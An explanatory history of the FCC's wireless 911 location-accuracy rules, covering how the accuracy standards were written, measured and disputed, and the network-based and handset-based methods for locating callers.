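# The FCC's wireless 911 location-accuracy rules as a performance-based hardware mandate

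## Why mobile 911 calls needed a location rule

The wireless 911 location-accuracy rules require mobile phone companies in the United States to tell emergency call centers where a caller is. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses those companies, adopted the first rules in June 1996 and has revised them repeatedly. It proposed further changes in March 2025 in *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025). From the start, the FCC set how accurate the reported location had to be and let the companies choose how to find it. Over the same period, GPS receivers became standard in mobile phones. How far the rules explain that is a practical question again, because some proposals for controlling AI chips would require the chips to have verifiable locations.

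### How a landline call carried an address

Americans have been able to dial 911 since 1968. With basic 911, the attendant at the call center (the local office that answers emergency calls) learns where the caller is by asking. By the mid-1990s most call centers had moved to "enhanced 911". The FCC's *Report and Order and Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (1996), which created the location rules, explains how enhanced 911 worked for a wired phone. The caller's number went with the call to the local telephone company. A database, which the telephone company usually maintained, matched the number to the right call center and routed the call there. The attendant received the number and the phone's location, which came from the telephone company's records.

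This chain could locate a caller without measuring a position because a wired phone stays where the company installed it, so its number was enough to find the address. An ambulance could set out for someone who could not speak or did not know where they were, and the attendant could call back if the line dropped. In 1996, 911 was available on 89 percent of landline phones, and about 85 percent of 911 services had some form of the enhanced system.

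A mobile number identifies an account, whose billing address may be far from the caller. The network could identify the antenna that picked up the call, but the caller was often moving and more than one antenna site might receive the signal, so even choosing the right call center was harder than for a landline. Mobile callers therefore got only basic 911, in which the attendant asked them questions, and the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1997) noted that many had difficulty describing exactly where they were. Firehouse's *Wireless Service*, a trade article for firefighters, called the mobile phone a "mixed blessing" for dispatchers. Calls now came from limited-access highways and remote areas, where there is often no address to give.

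The number of mobile 911 calls was rising fast. Mobile users made almost 18 million calls to 911 and similar numbers in 1994, according to figures the FCC took from the carriers' trade association. The association counted more than 21 million emergency calls in 1996, or about 59,000 a day. Subscribers numbered 33.8 million at the end of 1995, 40 percent more than a year earlier, and passed 50 million in the summer of 1997. In one survey, 62 percent of cellular users gave safety and security as their main reason for buying the phone. Many people were therefore buying mobile phones for emergencies but getting poorer emergency service from them than from their home phones.

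### Who wanted what

The main trade association for carriers, the companies that sell mobile service, was the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association (CTIA). Carriers bought phones from makers such as Motorola, Nokia and Ericsson. Qualcomm, which designs phone chips, joined the proceedings later, when it bought the GPS company SnapTrack in 2000. Smaller firms, including KSI and TruePosition, were developing equipment to locate phones and hoped to sell it to the carriers. The Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials (APCO) and the National Emergency Number Association (NENA) represented the thousands of 911 call centers, usually together with an organization for state 911 administrators.

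In October 1994 the FCC proposed a compulsory five-year schedule for locating mobile callers. Hardly anyone disputed that the feature was desirable, but the carriers objected to a mandate. They argued that the technology was unproven, with no standards or field tests, and that the FCC should rely on voluntary work, an advisory committee or the market. The public safety associations answered that without a schedule, progress would be slower than the public interest required. Several location vendors said that their systems were ready or could be ready in time, though they had an interest in saying so because a mandate would give them customers. The FCC's *Wireless Radio Services; Compatibility With Enhanced 911 Emergency Calling Systems* (1999) acknowledged that the rule had "created a business opportunity" for such firms and estimated that as many as 20 small companies were working on the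 problem.

The argument ended in a joint agreement, which CTIA and the three public safety associations filed on February 12, 1996. In it, CTIA accepted that carriers could locate callers within five years. The agreement dropped two of the FCC's proposals, an intermediate stage in the third year and a requirement to determine the caller's height. The parties also asked for a way to pay for the work. Some carriers, including BellSouth and GTE, still said that the industry could not meet the dates. The FCC adopted most of the agreement that June.

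The FCC issued the order without a firm idea of what it would cost. Estimates in the record ran from $510 million to $7.5 billion, depending on the technology, and the FCC reasoned only that mass production, competition and subscriber growth would lower the cost per customer. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, recorded that the FCC had prepared no cost-benefit analysis of the order and took the view that the law did not require one.

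### Phase I, Phase II and the call center's request

The 1996 order set two stages. In Phase I, carriers had to send the call center the caller's phone number and the location of the antenna site that received the call. The attendant could then call back and would know roughly which part of town or stretch of road the call came from. Carriers had to start Phase I by October 1, 1997 and finish it by April 1, 1998. In Phase II, they had until October 1, 2001 to send the latitude and longitude of the phone itself, at first to within 125 meters in about two-thirds of cases.

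Both duties applied only if a call center had asked for the service and could receive and use the information. The FCC did not want carriers to pay for a capability that nobody could use, such as sending coordinates to a call center whose equipment could not take them in. If the request came less than six months before the deadline, the carrier had six months from the request to comply. The original order also required that a mechanism exist for recovering the costs, which in practice meant state or local 911 fees or taxes. The FCC dropped that condition in December 1999, according to the GAO's *Wireless Radio Services; Compatibility With Enhanced 911 Emergency Calling Systems* (2000), but a carrier still did not have to provide the service without a valid request.

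Under the request condition, a carrier could be in breach from October 1, 2001 only in places where a call center had done its part. The deadline therefore did not ensure that mobile callers across the country could be located from that day. The FCC acknowledged in 1996 that the service would need many state and local bodies to decide separately to invest in their own equipment. The condition also left room for dispute about when a call center was ready. In July 2001, less than three months before the Phase II deadline, the FCC's *Wireless E911 Compatibility; Public Safety Answering Points* (2001) was still seeking comment on what made a request valid.

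### Setting the result and leaving the method open

Regulators can write a technical rule as a performance standard or a design standard. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method open, as when a rule requires a car to stop within a given distance from a given speed. A design standard prescribes the method or the part, such as disc brakes. An inspector can check compliance with a design standard by looking for the part, but the rule ties everyone to the technology available when it was written. A performance standard lets firms look for something cheaper or better, but somebody has to measure whether they have reached the result.

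The FCC deliberately made Phase II a performance standard. It wrote that its job was to "determine what capabilities must be achieved", and it left the detailed technical standards to carriers, public safety bodies, manufacturers and the industry's standards committees. It reasoned that those groups had the expertise, and that naming one technology in 1996, when several were still in development, might shut out a better one. In 1997 the FCC repeated that it intended the rules to be technology-neutral.

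The same 1996 order considered a proposal that was much closer to a design standard. A campaign group, the Ad Hoc Alliance for Public Access to 911, had petitioned for a rule requiring every newly built cellular phone to scan the channels of both local cellular systems and place 911 calls on the strongest. The FCC declined to adopt the rule, citing doubts about its feasibility, but asked for further comment. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the FCC objected in principle to rules about what goes into a phone.

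The FCC's 1996 rule did not specify a location method, but in practice only network-based location could satisfy it. The rule required a location for every 911 call in a requesting call center's area from a fixed date. Network-based location uses equipment in the carrier's own network to find a phone from its radio signals, so it works with phones people already own. Handset-based location depends on hardware or software inside the phone, and millions of subscribers would still have had old phones on that date. The FCC conceded in 1999 that its original rules had "as a practical matter" permitted only network-based methods, which in 1996 it had believed were the only ones that would work. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, likewise reported that everyone had expected network equipment like TruePosition's in 1996, and that GPS phones using technology like SnapTrack's came later. The FCC then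 rewrote the rule so that carriers could bring in new phones gradually. A performance standard can thus exclude a technology, as this one excluded GPS, through its deadline or coverage requirement without mentioning it.

### A hold on carriers, and through them on phone makers

The FCC has power over mobile carriers because they need its license to use radio spectrum, and it can make rules that license holders must follow. It based the 911 rules on sections 301 and 303(r) of the Communications Act, which cover licensing and rulemaking, and addressed them to "licensees". The rules covered cellular companies, the digital services then entering the market, and business radio operators that competed with them, but not satellite phone services or local dispatch radio. Congress backed the policy in October 1999 by passing the Wireless Communications and Public Safety Act.

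Phone makers held no such licenses, but the FCC could regulate them directly through equipment authorization, the technical approval a phone needs from the agency before it goes on sale. In 1994 the FCC asked whether to use that process to check phones for 911 features, whether to set cut-off dates for making, importing and marketing phones that lacked them, and whether to put warning labels on such phones. Public safety groups supported the idea. Carriers and manufacturers unanimously opposed it, arguing that nobody yet knew what the phones would have to do. Motorola argued that equipment added to the network might locate callers without any change to the phone. The FCC agreed that carriers would generally do the work in their networks, and it dropped the equipment rules as unnecessary.

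So the FCC had only indirect influence over phone makers, by its own choice. A small provision of the 1996 order shows how that influence was meant to work. The FCC wanted future phones to let a 911 call through even when the owner had locked the keypad. It told carriers to make "good faith efforts with manufacturers" to bring this about, rather than ordering manufacturers to build phones that way.

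This arrangement mattered much more once the FCC allowed handset-based location in 1999. A carrier that chose the method had to sell location-capable phones on a timetable, whether or not any call center had asked for the service, but it could sell only what manufacturers built. According to the FCC's *Fourth Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2000), Nokia and Motorola petitioned against the timetable, which bound the carriers but not them. They said it would tremendously burden their design and production and that they might be unable to make enough phones in time. Ericsson joined them in asking for a much slower schedule, while APCO, NENA and KSI opposed any delay. Qualcomm, which by then owned SnapTrack, suggested that a carrier should count as compliant if it had placed large enough orders with its suppliers early enough.

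Qualcomm's suggestion shows the weakness of regulating a product through its buyers. If the phones arrive late, the carrier has broken the rule but the manufacturer has not. Accepting timely orders as compliance would have been fairer to the carrier, but it would have left nobody answerable for the phones. Still, the manufacturers would be unlikely to have fought a timetable that didn't affect them. Their petition is good evidence that a duty on carriers affected how phones were designed and produced, at least while carriers were choosing GPS to comply.

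### Timeline, 1996 to 2025

- June 1996: the FCC adopts Phase I and Phase II.
- December 1997: the FCC requires carriers to pass on all 911 calls without first checking whether the caller is a customer.
- September 1999: the FCC opens Phase II to handset-based location.
- December 1999: the FCC removes the cost-recovery condition.
- August 2000: the FCC relaxes the timetable for selling location-capable phones.
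- 2007: the FCC takes up APCO's request that carriers meet the accuracy figures within each call center's area.
- 2010: the FCC revises the accuracy rules again, in the last major change before the indoor rules.
- 2015: the FCC adopts rules aimed at callers inside buildings, including their height.
- 2019: the FCC sets the accuracy figure for height.
- March 2025: the FCC proposes stricter rules on height and asks whether to abolish the old Phase II rules.

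## How the accuracy standard is written and measured

The 1996 accuracy requirement combined two tests that can give different results. The FCC's *Revision of the Commission's Rules To Ensure Compatibility with Enhanced 911* (1996), the order that created Phase II, required carriers to locate callers to within 125 meters in 67 percent of cases. It also required them to calculate accuracy by root mean square, a kind of average that gives large errors much more weight than small ones.

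To find the root mean square (RMS), a tester measures the error on each call, which is the distance between the caller's true position and the reported one. The tester squares the errors, averages the squares and takes the square root. For n calls with errors e₁ to eₙ:

RMS = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

Suppose a carrier locates nine callers with an error of 40 meters each and a tenth caller with an error of 600 meters. The squared errors add up to 374,400, of which the tenth call contributes 360,000. Their average is 37,440, so the root mean square error is about 193 meters. The carrier fails the 125-meter test even though it placed nine of the ten callers within 40 meters. In a hundred calls, one error of 1,250 meters would bring the root mean square to the 125-meter limit even if the other 99 positions were perfect.

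At first it was unclear which accuracy test applied. The I-95 Coalition, a group of East Coast transport agencies, warned that a carrier might locate 67 percent of phones perfectly, claim to comply, and neglect rural areas. The FCC (1997) answered that the root mean square of the location errors over all 911 calls had to be 125 meters or less. It estimated that if the errors followed a bell curve, roughly 67 to 75 percent of calls would then be located to within 125 meters. It defended the method by arguing that an error of 126 meters should not count the same as one of 1,126 meters, since responders who arrive at a slightly wrong place are still close to the caller.

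### Two percentiles instead of an average

Two years later the FCC gave up that argument and replaced the root mean square with what it called a "more workable and understandable standard". Carriers using handset-based location had to locate 67 percent of calls to within 50 meters and 95 percent to within 150 meters. Carriers using network-based location had to meet the same percentages at 100 and 300 meters.

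The ten calls in the example also fail this test, but for a different reason. Ninety percent of them are within 50 meters, which exceeds the required 67 percent, but 95 percent must be within 150 meters (or 300), and only 90 percent are. A carrier with twenty calls, nineteen with errors of 40 meters and one with an error of 600, would pass. The root mean square of those errors is about 140 meters, so the carrier would have failed under the old rule. If the largest error were 6,000 meters instead of 600, the carrier would still pass the percentile test, but the root mean square would rise to more than 1,300 meters.

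Conversely, a system that was always wrong by exactly 120 meters would have passed in 1996 and failed in 1999 under either pair of figures. The new standard thus required better results for the typical call but set no limit on the worst 5 percent. The FCC left out that 5 percent because radio location sometimes produces a poor position or none at all. In those cases the carrier was to send the location of the antenna site, as in Phase I.

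The FCC set stricter figures for handsets because it had allowed carriers to phase in new phones and wanted better accuracy in return for the delay. It based the figures on field trials, including one in King County, Washington, where the results were slightly better than the standard it set. Aerial, a carrier, objected that the FCC had adopted the figures without proper notice. PCIA, a trade association to which Aerial belonged, questioned whether the FCC had relied too heavily on GPS vendors and whether different figures for different technologies were competitively neutral. The FCC (2000) replied that it had raised the issue in earlier notices and that other trials had produced similar results.

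The evidence supports the claim that GPS phones could reach 50 meters, but PCIA's argument about neutrality was reasonable. A system that placed 67 percent of calls within 80 meters would meet that part of the standard if its equipment was in the network but fail it if the equipment was in the phone, even though the call center received equally good information. From 1999, the required accuracy depended partly on the method used, which a pure performance standard would not allow.

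### How a carrier could show that it complied

To measure its location errors, a carrier has to make test calls from places whose coordinates it already knows, because it cannot use ordinary 911 calls unless it knows where the callers were. The 1996 order required a carrier to demonstrate its accuracy if a call center asked, but did not specify a test procedure. Motorola suggested leaving measurement to industry standards groups, but the FCC refused in 1997 because it expected delay.

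In April 2000 the agency's engineers published the FCC's *Guidelines for Testing and Verifying the Accuracy of Wireless E911 Location Systems* (2000). The guidelines were voluntary, but a carrier that followed them gained a "strong presumption" that it had tested properly. They described a field test along these lines:

- A computer picks random points inside the test area, preferably weighted toward places where people make 911 calls.
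- The phone stays off, or in its normal low-power state, for at least 15 minutes before the test.
- A tester calls from each point, using the phone as customers would, for example held against the head or inside a vehicle.
- The system has 30 seconds to produce a position, and the latest one within that time counts.
- The tester compares it with the true position, which a precise GPS receiver can establish to within 3 to 5 meters.

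If a random point fell inside a building, the crew could choose which floor to test on. Calls that failed to connect did not count in the accuracy figures. Location systems were supposed to work at highway speed, but the guidelines left calls from moving vehicles for later because nobody had settled how to verify them.

A carrier could pass a small test by luck, so the guidelines called for enough calls to give 90 percent statistical confidence. With 75 test calls from a handset-based system, at least 57 (76 percent) had to be located within 50 meters and all 75 within 150 meters. The smallest sample in the guidelines was 45 calls. If only 95 percent of a system's positions are within 150 meters, the chance that 45 random test calls will all be within that distance is 0.95 to the power of 45, or just under 10 percent. A run of 45 without a miss is therefore the shortest that gives the required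 confidence. With 100 calls, one error could exceed 150 meters, provided that 75 calls were within 50 meters.

Some parties wanted a simpler system in which the FCC would approve a phone model after a successful trial. The FCC called this premature because nobody had identified which measurements would predict a phone's performance in the varied places people used it. Compliance therefore depended on a carrier's results in a particular area, and the size of that area mattered as much as the distances in the standard.

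### Averaging good areas with bad ones

Under the 1996 order, a carrier calculated its accuracy from all the 911 calls in "a service area" where it had to provide locations. The FCC did not say how large that area could be. The 2000 guidelines suggested using the territory of a call center. They also allowed carriers to combine areas, but not to use the same easy district in two tests.

A carrier could locate 80 percent of 9,000 calls in an urban county to within 50 meters, but only 10 percent of 1,000 calls in a rural county, and still pass the 67 percent test when the two are combined, because 7,300 of the 10,000 calls, or 73 percent, would be accurate. It would still pass, with 72 percent, if it located none of the rural calls to within 50 meters. The 95 percent requirement offers only limited protection. If every urban call was located to within 150 meters, half of the rural calls could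 be further off than that and the carrier would still meet the requirement.

A separate rural standard would have avoided part of this problem. In 1996 the location vendor KSI proposed an accuracy standard of 125 meters in urban areas and 1,000 meters in rural ones, both for 90 percent of calls. The FCC rejected the proposal because KSI had not defined "urban" and "rural" or explained how to treat the suburbs.

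In practice, carriers combined data from a whole state or region, according to the 2007 trade report *FCC sets E911 deadlines* in Urgent Communications. In October 2004, APCO asked the FCC to require carriers to meet the accuracy figures within each call center's territory. FCC chairman Kevin Martin later explained the complaint with an example from New York State, where accurate locations in Manhattan could raise the average without helping responders in Buffalo.

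### The 2007 order and its withdrawal

On September 11, 2007 the FCC (2007) granted the call centers' request and required carriers to meet the accuracy standard in every call center's territory by September 11, 2012. The text in the Federal Register (2008) set intermediate deadlines for progressively smaller areas. By 2008 a carrier had to comply within each "Economic Area", a large region. By 2010 it had to comply within each metropolitan or rural service area and in at least 75 percent of call center territories. In the remaining territories its errors could be up to 50 percent larger than the standard allowed, so a handset-based carrier had to locate 67 percent of calls within 75 meters.

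Call centers argued that an average over a large area gave them no information about the calls they received. Worse, a dispatcher might get a precise-looking position without knowing that it was unreliable. Many attendants still began by asking for the address of the emergency. Consumer Reports estimated that carriers failed to deliver accurate locations at the call center level in nearly half of the country.

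Carriers and others replied that existing technology could not meet the figures in every territory. Some proposed measuring by state instead, and some wanted an industry forum to study the matter first. The FCC rejected statewide measurement because it would leave rural callers in large states with the same problem. It also wrote that carriers "too often blur the distinction" between what is impossible and what merely costs more. Testing alone would have been expensive, because under the 2000 guidelines a carrier serving 1,000 call center territories would have needed at least 45,000 test calls to cover each one separately.

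The FCC had better evidence that averaging hid poor service than that carriers could fix it everywhere within five years. Commissioner Michael Copps, who voted for the order, cited a study of a small sample of call centers that found accuracy below the FCC's requirements in many cases (*Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, 2007). But he had asked the agency's engineers for two reports, on coverage inside buildings and on systems that combine network and handset methods, and neither was ready. The two leading public safety associations had suggested the intermediate deadlines only days earlier. Copps accepted that the decision carried some legal risk and said he would reconsider the dates if new evidence showed they were unrealistic. Another commissioner, Jonathan Adelstein, dissented in part because the FCC had not drawn on the expertise of industry and public safety in setting the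 details.

Sprint Nextel, T-Mobile and the Rural Cellular Association asked for a stay of the order in January 2008, and Verizon Wireless and AT&T followed in February. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. stayed the order on March 25. In July, two public safety groups, APCO and NENA, told the FCC that they would accept measurement by county. The FCC then cited their support for revised rules in asking the court to cancel the order and send it back. The court returned the matter to the FCC on September 17, so it never decided whether the 2007 deadlines were lawful or achievable.

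### The county compromise of 2010

In the summer of 2008, APCO and NENA negotiated new accuracy figures for handset-based carriers with Verizon Wireless and for network-based carriers with AT&T. Sprint Nextel supported the handset proposal. That November, the FCC made the proposals binding on Verizon and Sprint as conditions for approving corporate deals. T-Mobile agreed in June 2010 after winning some changes, and the FCC adopted the package as a general rule that September.

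Carriers could now choose to measure by county or by call center territory. Counties had the advantage of clear boundaries that seldom change, and many call centers already served exactly one county. Local bodies such as the New York City police still wanted measurement by call center, which gives more detailed results where a county has several call centers. The standard applied only to outdoor measurements, whereas the 2000 guidelines had included test points inside buildings.

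The FCC put the rule into effect on January 18, 2011, and the deadlines ran from that date.

| Deadline | Handset-based, in each county | Network-based: 67% of calls within 100 m | Network-based: 90% of calls within 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | – | 60% of counties | – |
| Year 2 | 67% within 50 m, 80% within 150 m | – | – |
| Year 3 | – | 70% of counties | 60% of counties |
| Year 5 | – | All counties | 70% of counties |
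| Year 8 | 67% within 50 m, 90% within 150 m | – | 85% of counties |

The FCC added a population test to stop network-based carriers from meeting the early targets by relying on thinly populated counties. The first 60 percent of counties had to contain at least 70 percent of the people the carrier covered, and the first 70 percent of counties had to contain at least 80 percent.

When accuracy is measured by county, the rural county in the earlier example fails regardless of the city's results. In exchange, the call centers accepted a weaker second figure. The 1999 rule had required 95 percent of handset-located calls to be within 150 meters. The new rule required 80 percent at first and 90 percent after eight years, and the FCC acknowledged that this relaxed the existing requirement. The ten calls with one error of 600 meters, which fail both the 1996 and 1999 tests, would pass the final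 version of this one. *FCC Accuracy Requirements for Wireless Carriers*, a magazine article from the call centers' association, APCO International, complained that 300 meters is more than three football fields and might be virtually useless in the center of a large city.

A handset-based carrier could also exclude up to 15 percent of counties from the 150-meter requirement because of heavy forest, which blocks satellite signals. Several carriers wanted the exclusion to cover any difficult terrain, and Verizon wanted carriers to be able to exclude counties for any reason. APCO and NENA objected that carriers could then exclude big cities, where tall buildings also obstruct signals, and the FCC limited the exclusion to heavy forest.

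Network-based carriers could exclude places from the accuracy standard where a phone was not in sight of at least three antenna sites, since their equipment needs three to calculate a position. The FCC feared that without this exclusion some carriers would shut down service in such places, leaving people unable to call 911. It limited the exclusion to eight years. Network-based and handset-based carriers both had to file lists of the places they excluded and send copies to the public safety associations.

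Small carriers objected to the cost. The Rural Telecommunications Group said that its members might have to build an extraordinary number of antenna sites just to locate callers, with few customers to pay for them. SouthernLINC, a regional carrier, pointed to the expense of statistically valid tests in every county. The FCC answered that none of them had estimated these costs and that they could apply for waivers. Its criticism of their evidence was fair, but the FCC gave no estimate of its own to show that the costs were bearable.

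### Counting GPS phones toward the network standard

AT&T and the public safety groups expected network equipment alone to miss the county figures in some places. They proposed that carriers add phones with assisted GPS, in which the network sends the phone satellite data to help it find its position. The rule let a carrier average the results from the two methods, weighted by the share of its subscribers who had GPS phones. If 60 percent of subscribers had them, and in one county 85 percent of GPS positions and 45 percent of network positions were within 100 meters, the blended result would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 45, or 69 percent, and the carrier would pass in a county where its network equipment alone would fail.

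Blending gave network-based carriers a strong reason to put GPS into their customers' phones without requiring it. Polaris Wireless, a location vendor, complained that the plan would push these carriers toward mainly handset-based technology. T-Mobile and two rural carrier groups had asked the FCC to go further, dropping the complicated benchmarks and requiring every 3G phone made in or imported into the United States after a certain date to have assisted GPS, with carriers upgrading their networks to use it. They argued that this would be easier to monitor and enforce.

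This was a request for a design standard from companies that the performance standard was supposed to leave free to choose their own methods. Meeting the performance standard and proving they had met it had become expensive, while a rule about phones would have moved much of the burden to manufacturers. APCO and NENA preferred deadlines with progress reports and waivers, and the FCC agreed with them. A GPS chip in a phone would not by itself have ensured that a call center received an accurate position. Ford's *FCC to sunset network-based accuracy rules for 911 service* reports that the FCC nevertheless decided in 2011 to phase out the separate network standard.

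### An error estimate with each call

Even in a county that meets the standard, some reported positions will be inaccurate, and the percentages do not help a dispatcher recognize them. The 2010 rule therefore required carriers, from the end of the second year, to send "confidence and uncertainty" data with each call if the call center asked for it. Uncertainty is a radius around the reported position, and confidence is the probability that the caller is within it. AT&T reported that carriers had agreed to use a confidence level of about 68 percent. At that level, an uncertainty of 30 meters would mean roughly a two in three chance that the caller was within 30 meters of the reported position.

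APCO explained that the uncertainty estimate would help when responders reached the reported position and saw no emergency. They would know to search nearby if the uncertainty was small, and the dispatcher would know to send more people if it was large. Staff at a center in Fairfax, Virginia, told the FCC's chairman in 2010 that poor location data could cost responders six minutes or more. The companies that carry calls between the mobile network and the call center also had to pass on the uncertainty data, because otherwise it would not have reached the dispatcher.

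The FCC also used the uncertainty data in a way that less obviously benefited the call centers. Once a carrier had tested in a county to establish a baseline, the FCC would monitor its accuracy through trends in that data and not require it to test again. The 2000 guidelines had recommended repeating the checks regularly. Telecommunications Systems, a location company, also wanted to avoid extensive initial testing, but the FCC declined.

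Dropping the repeat tests made county-level measurement affordable but somewhat less reliable. Uncertainty is the location system's own estimate of its error, so if network changes or new buildings made the positions worse and the estimate didn't reflect it, the uncertainty trend would look normal. Only test calls from known positions could reveal the problem, and the rule no longer required them after the baseline. When the FCC (2015) extended its accuracy rules to indoor calls, it required carriers to prove their technology in an industry test bed.

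## Network-based location

Every mobile phone sends a radio signal during a call, and a carrier can use equipment in its own network to locate the phone from that signal. The call needs only one tower, but others nearby can usually pick up the same signal. The network can work out where the signal came from by comparing what several towers receive.

### Finding a phone from time differences

The large carriers that used network equipment mostly chose a method called time difference of arrival. A radio signal reaches a near tower slightly before a distant one, and the size of the delay shows how much nearer the first tower is. The system works in four steps:

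- The caller dials 911 and the phone transmits.
- Receivers at several towers record the signal and timestamp it with synchronized clocks.
- A computer compares the recordings in pairs, shifting one against the other until they match best. The shift is the difference in arrival time.
- The computer turns each time difference into a curve on the map and finds the point where the curves cross.

Suppose the phone transmits at time t₀ from a point at distance d₁ from one tower and d₂ from another. The signal travels at the speed of light, c, so it arrives at t₁ = t₀ + d₁/c and t₂ = t₀ + d₂/c. The network does not know t₀, but subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

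d₁ − d₂ = c (t₁ − t₂)

If the signal reaches tower B two microseconds (millionths of a second) after tower A, the phone is 600 meters nearer to A. Many positions fit this measurement. If the towers are 3 kilometers apart, the phone could be on the line between them, 1,200 meters from A and 1,800 from B, or off to one side, 2,000 meters from A and 2,600 from B. All such points form a hyperbola, a curve on which the distances to two fixed points always differ by the same amount. A third tower gives a second hyperbola, and the phone is where the two cross. If they cross twice, the system needs a fourth tower, or the known coverage of the antenna handling the call, to choose between the points.

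The towers' clocks must agree very closely. Light travels about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a timing error of 100 nanoseconds changes the calculated difference in distance by about 30 meters. The ITU's *Comparison of time-difference-of-arrival and angle-of-arrival methods of signal geolocation* (2014), a report from the United Nations telecommunications agency, identifies synchronization as what had been the main obstacle to wider civilian use of the method. Satellite navigation largely removed that obstacle, because a GPS receiver at each tower can keep the clocks within 20 nanoseconds of each other, equivalent to about 6 meters. Network-based location can therefore also depend on GPS, with the receivers at the towers instead of in the phone.

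Two other methods also work with any phone. The first, angle of arrival, uses an array of antennas at each tower to measure the signal's direction, and the lines from the towers cross at the phone. The position error grows with distance, so an error of one degree is about 17 meters at one kilometer and 87 meters at five. The arrays are also more complex than the simple antennas used for time difference, and they may need calibration on site.

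Signal fingerprinting compares the pattern of echoes reaching the towers with a database of patterns from known places. In a state-audited 1999 trial in Billings, Montana, a system from U.S. Wireless located analog phones to within 85.7 meters in 67 percent of single attempts. According to the FCC, continuous tracking and a better way of choosing among estimates improved that to about 20 meters. The method works best in cities, where buildings create many echoes.

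### What makes the position wrong

Echoes can cause errors in time-difference location. A signal that bounces off a building or hillside travels farther than one that goes straight to the tower. If the detour adds 300 meters, the echo arrives a microsecond late, and a receiver that times the echo instead of the direct signal puts the phone on the wrong curve. Software can often separate the two, but separating them is harder when the signal occupies a narrow band of frequencies, because its features change slowly and the echo blurs into the original. The ITU cites a system that located narrowband analog phones in dense cities with a root mean square error of less than a few hundred feet.

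The system also fails if fewer than three towers receive the signal, because two towers give only one curve and no crossing point. Comparing recordings helps because it can detect a signal too weak for a tower to use for a call, but thinly populated areas may have no third tower in range.

Even with enough towers, the result depends on their arrangement. Suppose that, seen from the phone, the directions to two towers are separated by an angle θ. A small timing error Δt then moves the curve sideways by about

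c Δt / (2 sin(θ/2))

An error of 100 nanoseconds moves the curve 15 meters if the phone is directly between the towers, 30 meters if the towers are 60 degrees apart as seen from the phone, and about 170 meters if they are only 10 degrees apart. The method is therefore most accurate when towers surround the caller.

Rural towers often stand in a line along a highway. Differences in when a caller's signal reaches them can be used to estimate how far along the highway the caller is, but barely how far from it. A caller 50 meters to the side of a straight road is only 25 centimeters farther from a tower 5 kilometers away than someone on the road, which adds less than a nanosecond to the signal's travel time. At 500 meters from the road, the extra distance is still only 25 meters. The side of the road can't be determined either, because matching points on the left and right give identical time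 differences. Measuring angles does not help much with a caller on the road, since every line of direction runs along it.

Errors in the carrier's own records make this worse. Vetter wrote in *FCC E911 location ruling the first step* that recorded tower antenna positions are commonly wrong by 30 to 50 meters, and that where towers are sparse and lie in similar directions, an error of 15 to 30 meters could put the phone's estimated location off by more than 500 meters. He worked for Sunsight Instruments, which sells antenna-alignment equipment, so he had a commercial interest in the problem. But the formula gives errors of that size when two towers are about two or three degrees apart as seen from the phone.

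GPS has roughly the opposite weakness. Phones in open country usually have a clear line of sight to the satellites, but in cities, where towers are plentiful, tall buildings block the satellite signals. The choice of method therefore affected which callers were hardest to find.

### Covering every phone, at a cost

Network-based location appealed to regulators mainly because it covered every phone already in use, which let the FCC set a short timetable. The eCFR's *911 Service*, the government's online text of the regulation, required a carrier using this method to cover half of its service area or population within six months of a call center's request, and all of it within 18 months. These deadlines could fall no earlier than October 2001 and October 2002, respectively.

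Network-based location required equipment at a large number of towers. The FCC's *Report to Congress on the Deployment of E-911 Phase II Services* (2005) explained that carriers could keep costs down by using existing antennas, but that some would have to build extra sites just to receive signals, particularly in rural areas. AT&T Wireless told Congress in 2003 that permits for new antennas were among the causes of its delays.

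In 2000 the FCC concluded that carriers would have few, if any, network costs under arrangements that two vendors had proposed. Cell-Loc had offered to locate 911 callers without charging the carriers and to earn its money from commercial location services, and U.S. Wireless had a similar plan. The FCC's conclusion was a reasonable reading of the offers, but both plans depended on a market for location services that hardly existed yet.

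The carrier's radio system also mattered. Verizon Wireless and Sprint used CDMA, a digital standard in which a phone's signal is hard to receive at more than one tower. Vendors had reported successful trials of network-based location on CDMA by 2000, but both carriers ended up using assisted GPS. Verizon had first chosen network equipment, then asked the FCC in June 2001 to let it change, citing doubts about accuracy.

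Small rural carriers had trouble with both methods. James Callahan ran MobileTel, which served about 3,300 square miles of mostly rural Louisiana. He told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Wireless E-911 Implementation* (2003) hearing that many of his customers relied on older, powerful analog phones, which left him only network-based location. But he knew of no rural carrier whose vendor would guarantee its system would meet the FCC's figures. He was asking for looser standards, so he had reason to stress the difficulty, but small carriers' slow progress suggests it was real. By March 2005, only ten of roughly 390 were known to be providing Phase II to any call center, and four of those used network equipment.

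### The GSM carriers' false start

VoiceStream (later T-Mobile), Cingular and AT&T Wireless were building networks on GSM, the digital standard used in most of the world. In 2000 GSM served only a small share of American subscribers, and several location vendors had not begun testing their equipment on it. VoiceStream proposed a location method called enhanced observed time difference (E-OTD).

E-OTD uses the same geometry in the other direction. The phone measures when signals arrive from several towers, and a receiver at a known fixed point measures the same signals. A computer in the network compares the two sets of times to calculate the phone's position. The phone needs new software but no GPS chip, and VoiceStream said the network would need no new hardware or changes to its antenna structures, so E-OTD looked cheap. However, like GPS, it could not locate the phones customers already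 had.

VoiceStream said E-OTD would achieve 100 meters at first and 50 meters within two years. It had trial evidence for the first figure, including early results from Houston, but the second was a forecast. The FCC approved VoiceStream's plan in August 2000 and similar plans from Cingular and AT&T Wireless in October 2001. Starting in October 2003, all three carriers had to meet the stricter handset standard.

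The plan collapsed a year before that date. In early October 2002 Cingular stopped shipments of E-OTD equipment because it doubted that the method would be accurate enough in rural areas, according to Phone Scoop's *Cingular Rethinks E-OTD for E-911* (2002). Days later, Phone Scoop's *AT&T To Switch E-911 Technology* (2002) reported that E-OTD was failing to meet the FCC's accuracy figures in AT&T Wireless's tests. GSM networks in the United States were still sparse, and a phone within range of only a few towers, or of several in the same direction, is hard to locate accurately whether the phone or the network takes the measurements.

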